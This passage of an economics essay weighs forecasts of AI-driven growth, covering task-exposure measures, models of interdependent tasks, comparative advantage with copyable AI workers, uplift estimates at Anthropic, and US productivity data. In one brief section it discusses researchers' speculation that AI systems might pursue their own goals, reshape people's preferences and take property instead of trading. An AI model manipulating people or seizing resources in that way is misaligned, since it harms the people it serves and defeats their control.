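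An elasticity (σ) estimated from past changes may not hold when machines do nearly everything. Most estimates come from changes in wages and machine costs that left much of the economy's work in human hands. The formula for 95% of tasks applies these estimates to an economy nobody has observed and assumes that σ stays constant. Given time, firms can redesign products to avoid a scarce task, as restaurants do when they replace table service with a counter. That would make the long-run elasticity higher than the estimates from past data.

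The error could also go the other way. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Cheap software can't make up for a lack of either. If the last tasks to be automated are also the hardest to do without, the elasticity will fall as automation proceeds.

Computer prices fell enormously and computing's share of income still fell, which partly rebuts the reply. But computing was only a few percent of the economy, and its share had risen from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when businesses were finding new uses for it. With an elasticity of 0.3, falling prices alone would not have produced that rise.

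Estimates of the elasticity from other kinds of data also disagree. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a common value that goes back to a study of only three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. The choice matters less for their scenarios, because AI does at most about 30% of tasks and doesn't make them free. It matters much more when forecasting near-complete automation. In the example where 95% of tasks are free and workers don't move to the remaining tasks, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the gain from 20-fold to 8,000-fold.

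If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, the elasticity no longer limits growth, because no human tasks remain to hold it back.

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh in which reaching full automation within 20 years raises growth roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, cites a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly from automation coming sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Better estimates of the elasticity would not settle the timing, which depends on when machines become cheaper than people at the last few tasks.

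## Can work be divided into tasks, and inputs into labour and capital?

Task-based models split work into separate tasks, and split whatever performs those tasks into labour and capital. Both divisions describe today's economy well enough for many purposes, but AI may change how tasks fit together, and it may not be clearly either labour or capital.

### What task lists leave out

Most estimates of exposure start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by the tasks workers perform. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a version that lists 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Because O\*NET describes jobs as people do them now, it can include drafting a contract but is likely to miss the work that connects tasks, such as remembering why the client rejected the last draft.

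Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a 2023 study led by Tyna Eloundou at OpenAI, which counted an O\*NET task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that Eloundou's team warned their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks misrepresents how people do most jobs. People who use the scores often leave out that warning.

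Task lists also go out of date. O\*NET's maintainers have added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, but the database still has no separate category for the data workers who help build AI systems. People are also combining old tasks in new ways. Of the work messages to ChatGPT that concern an occupation-specific activity, 43.5% concern one that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's, according to a finding cited in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. On Upwork, AI-related job postings more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI, and a task list could include all of those tasks without showing that one job combines them.

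Exposure scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rules, and the models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

Even if every task were rated correctly, researchers would still have to choose how to add up the ratings. The 2023 study gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and ½ if the model would also need extra software. Suppose a clerk spends 20% of the day on tasks of the first kind and 40% on tasks of the second. The clerk's exposure is 20% if the second kind counts for nothing, 40% at half weight and 60% at full weight. Mouchel and colleagues found that this weight explains more of the gap between their index and the 2023 scores than disagreement about what AI can do. Their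 main index counts fewer workers as exposed than the 2023 scores do at half weight, but more than they do at zero weight. Data can't show which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much software that nobody has built should count today.

### From exposure to job loss

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats exposure, adoption, reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. Suppose AI could speed up 60% of the work in an accounts department. The firm uses it for half of that work and saves half the time there, so it needs 15% fewer hours. If lower prices then bring in 18% more business, it needs 0.85 × 1.18 = 1.003 times the original hours, and nobody loses a job. If business doesn't grow, the firm can cut staff or give them other work.

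Adoption is still far below exposure. Mouchel and colleagues matched O\*NET tasks to Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude, and found use in only 7.6% of the tasks. This figure understates the use of AI as a whole, because the data cover one company's products, leave out rarely used tasks and exclude use for tasks that the 2023 study rated as unexposed. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used public chat records and found that only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with Anthropic's earlier estimate of 4%. Many of the public chats involved models as old as GPT-3.5, so the 0.4% figure is a poor guide to use in late 2026.

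Chin and colleagues provide some evidence on the later stages. If ChatGPT simply substituted for freelancers, the categories of work people used it for relatively often would lose share on Upwork, and the others would gain share. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories changed this way, and the other 20 moved in the opposite direction. About half would have matched the prediction by chance, so the pattern is real but has many exceptions.

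The effect on wages depends on which tasks software takes over, according to an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If it instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment can rise while wages fall. Two occupations with the same exposure score could therefore change in opposite ways.

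### When tasks depend on one another

In the previous section's models, tasks affect each other through prices and the movement of workers, but how someone does one task doesn't change how well they do the next. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker also has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks.

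Suppose a consultant has six hours for research, analysis and a presentation. The quality of each part equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the project is the product of the three qualities. Two hours on each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A machine can do any part at a quality of 1.4, which is worse than the consultant's 2. If the machine takes over the research, the consultant can spend three hours on each remaining part, and the value rises to 1.4 × 3 × 3 = 12.6. If it also takes over the analysis, the value falls to 1.4 × 1.4 × 6 = 11.8. Automating the research raised the quality of the consultant's analysis from 2 to 3, so the machine is no longer good enough to take over the analysis.

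Each of the three tasks looked worth automating when judged on its own. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that add up tasks will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this. Workers' income can even rise while they still do the tasks that limit quality. Using a different model, Freund and Mann (2026) similarly project in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that moderate exposure benefits workers on average.

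Links between tasks can also lead to more automation. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand or ask AI to do it, check the result and repeat until it is right. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one. The costs in their example are in units of working time:

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected cost with AI |
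|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and only the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three in a row, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565 and takes 4 units to check, so the expected cost is 4/0.2565, or about 15.6. AI should therefore do the first two steps as well, even though a person is better at them, because that avoids the cost of doing or checking them separately.

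The result depends on the model's assumption that checking the final output reveals a mistake in any earlier step, and takes no longer for a chain of three steps than for one. In this example, checking the chain could take up to about 9 units instead of 4 before handling the steps separately took less time. Tracing every number in a report back to its source could easily take a worker longer than that.

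The order of steps matters too. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, two steps suit AI fairly well and two don't. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI, but if the suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the total cost falls by about 13%. The exposure score is the same in both cases. In the second arrangement, improvements in AI have no effect until its success rate on the suitable steps reaches about 61%, when it takes over both at once. A steady rise in capability can therefore suddenly change the share of tasks automated.

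O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues used a business database that does, and asked a language model to put O\*NET's tasks in order. In both datasets, the steps that AI performs cluster more than chance would predict. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is also more likely to perform them where it performs the neighbouring steps. These results fit the theory, but neighbouring steps may also share features that make them easy for AI, and the researchers can only partly rule this out.

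Employers can also redraw jobs. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets set prices for jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. A Princeton summary of a talk by Garicano gives the example of radiologists, who besides reading scans talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace them, but hiring has since reached record levels. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI may change jobs without automating anything, by reducing the information lost when work passes from one person to another.

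### When partial automation is cheaper

A firm can also automate part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often the cheapest option, because each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last.

Suppose a firm spends $500,000 a year on staff who inspect photographs of parts. An AI system that handles 90% of the photographs costs $10,000 a year, one that handles 99% costs $100,000, and one that handles 99.9% costs $1 million. Staff inspect the rest. The total costs are $60,000, $105,000 and about $1 million, so the firm should choose the 90% system. If twenty such firms share the cost of one system, their combined costs are $1.01 million, $200,000 and $1.01 million, so the 99% system is cheapest.

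Li and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this reasoning to 420 computer vision tasks. If each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay that goes to vision tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. The share is much higher if a provider can sell one system to the whole economy. They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. But partial automation can still leave workers with little to do. In the example, it removes 90% of the inspection work for one firm and 99% for twenty.

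### Is AI labour or capital?

In economics, capital means things that people produce, own and accumulate, such as tractors. Labour is the work people do, and nobody can own the people themselves. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued in 2026 that this distinction works because several differences between the two usually occur together. A farmer makes decisions and learns new tasks, while a tractor does neither, and a factory can double its output of tractors much faster than a country can double its number of farmers. Advanced AI could be copied like capital but act, learn and invent like labour, and it might be owned by people or own itself.

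Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2025 about a future AI that could found companies, do research and operate robots. Two familiar economic principles would both apply to it. The first is that extra workers needn't drive wages down over the long run, because there is always more useful work to find. The second is that producing more of a good makes it cheaper, because manufacturers learn from experience. If AI could do any job, lower costs would lead to more AI, which would find more work to do and lower costs further. Byrnes concludes that the price of AI would never settle at an equilibrium, and that the economy would grow explosively.

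One commenter replied that a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while both keep growing. Economists also have ways to represent this kind of growth. If machines can do every task, output is proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = A × K

If each unit of machines produces A units of output a year, the economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction δ of its machines wears out each year, output grows at a rate of sA − δ. With A = 0.5, s = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, that is 10% a year with no workers. Cheaper machines would raise A and speed up growth. Korinek and Suh's full-automation model already includes much of what Byrnes thinks economists overlook.

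Economists don't always keep labour and capital apart either. They call skills "human capital" because people acquire them by investing in education and earn a return on them, as they would on a machine. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) describes task-based models as having "no sharp distinction between capital and labor", since either can do a given task. Such a model can represent AI as a kind of capital that does everything people do. But people can't sell their education or quickly copy it, so the concept of human capital offers little guidance on what happens when skills can be copied.

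The economist Jakub Growiec proposes dividing inputs differently, into hardware and software. Hardware performs physical actions, and software processes information.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | carrying bricks | a crane |
| **Software** | planning the building | an AI system that designs it |

Growiec separates the rows of this table, whereas the usual division between labour and capital separates the columns. People and machines can replace each other within a row, but production needs both rows. If AI made planning almost free, builders would still need cranes or people to lift the bricks, so output would rise only as fast as physical capacity. Growiec's division shows more clearly than the usual one why cheaper thinking could make robots more valuable. It is less useful for a job like wiring a house, where an electrician plans and acts at once, and it doesn't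 show who owns the machines or receives the income.

### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Some economists reassure workers with the theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 articles or check 50 invoices in an hour, while a person can write one article or check five invoices. If the person spends an hour checking invoices, the AI has a tenth of an hour free to write ten more articles. A firm that pays $100 for an hour of AI time should therefore be willing to pay the person up to $10 an hour.

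That wage depends on AI time being scarce. If the firm can start another copy for 50 cents an hour, it will pay at most 5 cents for the same five invoices. In the notation of the task-based model,

w ≤ r × (the largest value of aᵢ/bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are again what a person and a machine can produce in an hour of task i, and w and r are what that hour costs. The theorem is still true, because both sides gain from any trade that takes place. But r has fallen by a factor of 200, and so has the most a person can earn.

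What a wage can buy also depends on prices. Articles would now cost half a cent each, so 5 cents would still buy ten. It might not buy a meal, because food requires land and energy, which AI might not make much cheaper. The wage could then fall below what a person needs to live. Kulveit points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages 10,000 times lower than the minimum wage. If explaining a job to a person and checking the work costs more than the job is worth, nobody will hire that person. Kulveit compares this with five-year-olds, who are practically unemployable in a modern economy.

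The inequality allows wages to stay high if an essential task still needs people, because bᵢ is then zero and the limit disappears. Wages could also stay high while a shortage of chips or electricity keeps r high. One commenter on Byrnes's argument expected such a shortage to slow growth. Byrnes replied that AI systems would design around scarce components, and that the brain proves human-level computing needs only common materials. His reply addresses what is physically possible, but wages in the meantime also depend on how quickly it could be built.

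### Consumers, preferences and property

Kulveit also questions assumptions about what an economy is for. In standard models, people are the consumers, and profits matter because they eventually go to people. If AI systems owned capital and pursued their own goals, their spending would look like consumption. Electricity for an AI system is an intermediate input if the system counts as a machine, but final consumption if it counts as a consumer.

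Models also usually take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to young children, whose parents can change what they want by persuading them or just by explaining consequences. If AI could do the same to adults, higher spending would be weaker evidence that they were better off.

A third assumption is that property rights will hold. Ownership is often an entry in a database, and it lasts only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. Byrnes adds that textbook economics explains why trade is better than isolation, but not why a much stronger party would trade instead of taking what it wants.

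Kulveit illustrates how the chance of error grows with the number of such assumptions. If a conclusion depends on ten of them, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation is too pessimistic for many forecasts, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that any one failure overturns the conclusion.

A sympathetic commenter asked which conclusions fail, since predictions of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, seem to follow whether or not AI systems consume or influence people's preferences. Kulveit named Acemoglu's forecast and an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, and argued that their central assumptions are unstated and unlikely to hold. But Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because of its inputs, as the comparison with Aghion and Bunel showed, so the commenter's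 objection is a good one for forecasts of output. It is weaker for wages, because the usual argument that comparative advantage protects them fails if firms can copy AI workers cheaply. It is also weaker for living standards, because a model that assumes people own the machines can't show whether they would keep them.

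## If AI makes a researcher several times faster, what has been multiplied?

Task-based forecasts need an estimate of how much AI saves on the work it does. Economists usually take this estimate from experiments in which people do tasks with and without AI. AI researchers call such a gain "uplift", meaning the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of a worker, a team or a research programme.

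The size of the speedup depends heavily on what is measured. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll, the median researcher there guessed that AI had raised their output fourfold. In April, the company judged that AI was still "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. All three could be true, because the first is about code merged, the second about a researcher's own output, and the third about the company's overall progress.

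| Quantity | What it counts | Why it can rise faster than the next quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text that engineers add to the codebase | AI may write longer code for the same function |
| Time saved on chosen tasks | Hours with AI compared with hours without it | People choose tasks that suit AI |
| A worker's total output | The value of everything the person produces | Colleagues and computers may not keep up |
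| Speed of a research programme | How fast a team finds better methods | Progress also comes from larger training runs |
| Pace of AI progress | How fast models become more capable | |

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and AI makes it eight times as fast. A project with the same mix of work then takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 as long, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

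Smaller speedups in engineering also lead to even smaller speedups in overall progress. By one 2026 estimate, AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. If gains multiply, this implies that engineering has a weight of 0.30 to 0.39 in AI progress, since 1.6^0.30 = 1.15 and 1.6^0.39 = 1.20. The remaining weight belongs to other inputs, such as choosing experiments and having enough chips to run them.

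### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

In the best-known measurement of time saved by AI, developers took longer when they could use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

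Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown result is out of date. It came from experts who knew their code unusually well, using tools far behind current ones. The gap between the experts' believed and measured speed still matters, because many recent estimates of uplift rely on people's beliefs about their own speed.

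In the trial, AI probably also made the developers write more code while making them slower. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, looked at the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI (95% confidence interval).

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Both choices removed work on which AI helped most, so the measured gain was probably too small.

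Some people nevertheless reported that the second trial had found an 18% productivity gain. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* corrects this reading. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for a comparison.

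### Time saved on work nobody would have done

Selection can also make gains look too large. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks, each worth $100 and each taking an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them, so all eight take six hours. With nothing else waiting, the programmer spends the last two hours of the workday having AI build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is worth only $50.

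The programmer did the four ordinary tasks that suited AI twice as fast, so an experiment that used only those tasks would show a 2-fold gain. The whole day's work would have taken 28 hours without AI, so an estimate based on the finished work would show a 3.5-fold gain. But the value of that work rose only 6%, from $800 to $850.

Anthropic gives a real example of such work. In April 2026, its model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists it among the work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", so the company gained the value of having fewer errors, which could be more or less than the four years of salary it would have paid a person to make the fixes.

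Epoch AI examined contributions to OpenAI's coding tool Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. It treats these estimates of working time as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

The estimates are also rough. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from records of people's sessions with coding agents, how long the work would have taken by hand. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, on a sample of only 34.

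Another approach is to ask about value instead of time. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable (reported in VibecodedThis, *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*). Value is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but respondents have to imagine what they would have done without AI. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic's March poll of 130 researchers asked about projects they would have worked on regardless, which excludes the dashboards. Even so, Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below four.

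Counting the share of work that AI does wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes publishing that share for the company's own research. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog had objected that such measures ignore how AI changes what work a company does. In the example, if half the work on the programmer's four AI-assisted tasks is credited to AI, then AI did 22 of the 28 hours' worth of work. That 79% share is compatible with a 6% gain in value.

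### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. The figure also counts some code that neither people nor AI wrote. Claude wrote just over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. If total output was eight times the old level, the rest would be about 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to write altogether, even though some of them say they no longer write code. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes files generated by other software and lines its records failed to attribute to Claude.

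Kwa argued in a 2026 note that the figure still implies a large gain for each researcher. The note starts with a standard production function called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = c^β × n^(1−β)

Y is a researcher's output, c is the amount of code they produce, n is the amount of everything else (such as planning experiments and interpreting results), and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and leaves the rest unchanged, output rises by a factor of

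U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or 2.83. Kwa calls this serial uplift, which means AI helps as much as if each researcher did everything 2.83 times as fast. Having 2.83 times as many researchers would be parallel uplift, which would usually help less because people in a larger team have to coordinate and wait for one another.

The calculation relies on five assumptions:

- A line of code is worth as much as it was before AI.
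- Coding took half of researchers' time.
- AI speeds up nothing except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.
- The elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1.

The elasticity has surprisingly little effect on uplift. If it is 0.5, researchers have little use for extra code without more of everything else. They would write eight times as much only if coding had become about 23 times as fast, and they would spend most of the time saved on other work, so uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, coding has to be only 4.8 times as fast, because researchers would choose to spend 83% of their time on it, and uplift would be 2.91. A lower elasticity implies a larger coding speedup, but a given speedup then produces less uplift. These two effects almost cancel when M is near e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close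 to that.

Kwa also infers that code and other work can't be strict complements, which researchers have to use in fixed proportions. If they were, output and the amount of code could at most double, as under Amdahl's law. But a reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong pointed out that this inference assumes researchers don't waste effort on code. Someone who enjoys building things with AI might produce eight times as much code even if only twice as much were useful.

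The share of time spent coding affects the uplift much more than the elasticity does. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median answer from people he asked. A share of one third gives an uplift of 2, the cube root of 8, while a share of 70% gives 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before 2025.

Kwa tested the assumption about code quality in two ways. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift estimate falls from 2.83 to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, roughly the middle estimate from METR's first trial, uplift falls further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. But if AI makes the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely.

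Nate Rush, a co-author of the first trial, agreed that twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is around 2.5-fold. The formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also questioned which employees the average covers.

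Kwa's best reply is that AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, and code per person kept growing after that. It rose from 2.5 times the old level in that quarter to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two. If newer models are not much wordier, wordiness explains little of this later growth. Growth in low-value code could still explain some of it, and Rush's doubts seem reasonable while nobody outside Anthropic can sort the code by how useful it was.

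### From a researcher to a research programme

A faster researcher speeds up a research programme only if the rest of the programme can keep up. Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of ten hypotheses a month, and its technicians can test ten. If AI lets the scientists think of twenty, the laboratory still tests only ten, and its backlog grows by ten a month. The scientists can pick better ideas from the longer list, but the laboratory won't run more tests until its technicians get faster too.

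Anthropic has had the same problem. Human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and staff now have more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Research on AI also needs computation for experiments. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computation)^0.45

If computation stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa suggests that this gap between uplift and research speed is why his uplift estimate exceeds 2 while Anthropic reported an overall gain well below 2. Growth in computation also makes it hard to tell how much of a speedup comes from AI. By Kwa's figure, computation is tripling every year, which alone raises research inputs by a factor of 3^0.45 = 1.6.

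Faster research then has to turn into more capable models. Growth in effective compute comes only partly from better methods, and the rest comes from larger training runs. If methods supply half to two thirds of that growth and improve 1.77 times as fast, while training runs grow at their old rate, overall progress is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 |
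| A researcher's total output | 2.8 |
| Speed of research into better methods | 1.8 |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.4 to 1.5 |

These factors come from simple formulas with guessed weights, and allowing for Rush's objection would lower all but the first. A 1.4-fold speed-up is still large, since it would fit about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace into a year.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

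Researchers can also measure the pace of progress directly and then ask how much of any change is due to AI. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

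The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

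As with any capability index, "twice as fast" on this one may not be twice as fast by another measure. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, and the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) finds the result significant despite these limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but cautions that it may not carry over to more complex work.

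METR also estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, which is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic sped up then because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

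Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It did so to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

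METR accepts no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

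The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A measurement that could be off by half can't establish whether the true factor is above or below 2.

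Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's result to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If the overall pace of progress has doubled and training runs have grown no faster, better methods must be arriving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. If labour and computation for experiments matter equally, the researcher speed-up must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate for late 2026 to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

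That is far above Kwa's 2.5, although some of the gap is real change, since Kwa counted only gains from code and used data from the spring. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of a roughly twelvefold gain as support, but this kind of evidence was wrong even about the direction of the effect in METR's first trial.

Working backwards from the rate of progress to researchers' speed also magnifies errors. With Cotra's method, before allowing for easy discoveries running out, a doubling of the rate of progress implies that researchers are roughly 6 to 9 times as fast. METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold increase in that rate, which includes other developers' models, implies that they are only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast.

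## Do productivity statistics show the effect of AI?

Unlike the uplift estimates, national productivity statistics don't rely on people's guesses about their own speed. If AI is making the economy more efficient, output per hour should eventually rise faster.

US labor productivity has risen faster lately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a revised release from December, raises estimated growth in nonfarm businesses over the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 2.1% to 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is fast only compared with the slow years before it. Economists disagree about how much of the pickup comes from AI.

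### The Federal Reserve staff paper

In the Federal Reserve Board staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. They expect large and lasting effects eventually, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

More than 40% of US workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day, according to the Federal Reserve paper covered in 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report. The paper also cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of firms use AI, and other studies that put the share between 58% and 78%. These estimates depend on the wording of the question, the sample and the weights. Weights matter because large firms adopt AI more often. In 2018, fewer than 6% of US firms regularly used AI, but those firms employed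 18% of workers, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*. Firms that use AI also tend to confine it to a few functions, such as IT and marketing, and seldom use it in research and development, where it might do most for long-run growth. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, likewise describe adoption among US firms as widespread but shallow.

Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors older than generative AI. The economist Chad Syverson (2026) makes a similar argument based on timing. He finds that output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. This acceleration began a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investment in AI was still very small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at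 high rates as the pandemic eased, which could have moved workers into more productive firms.

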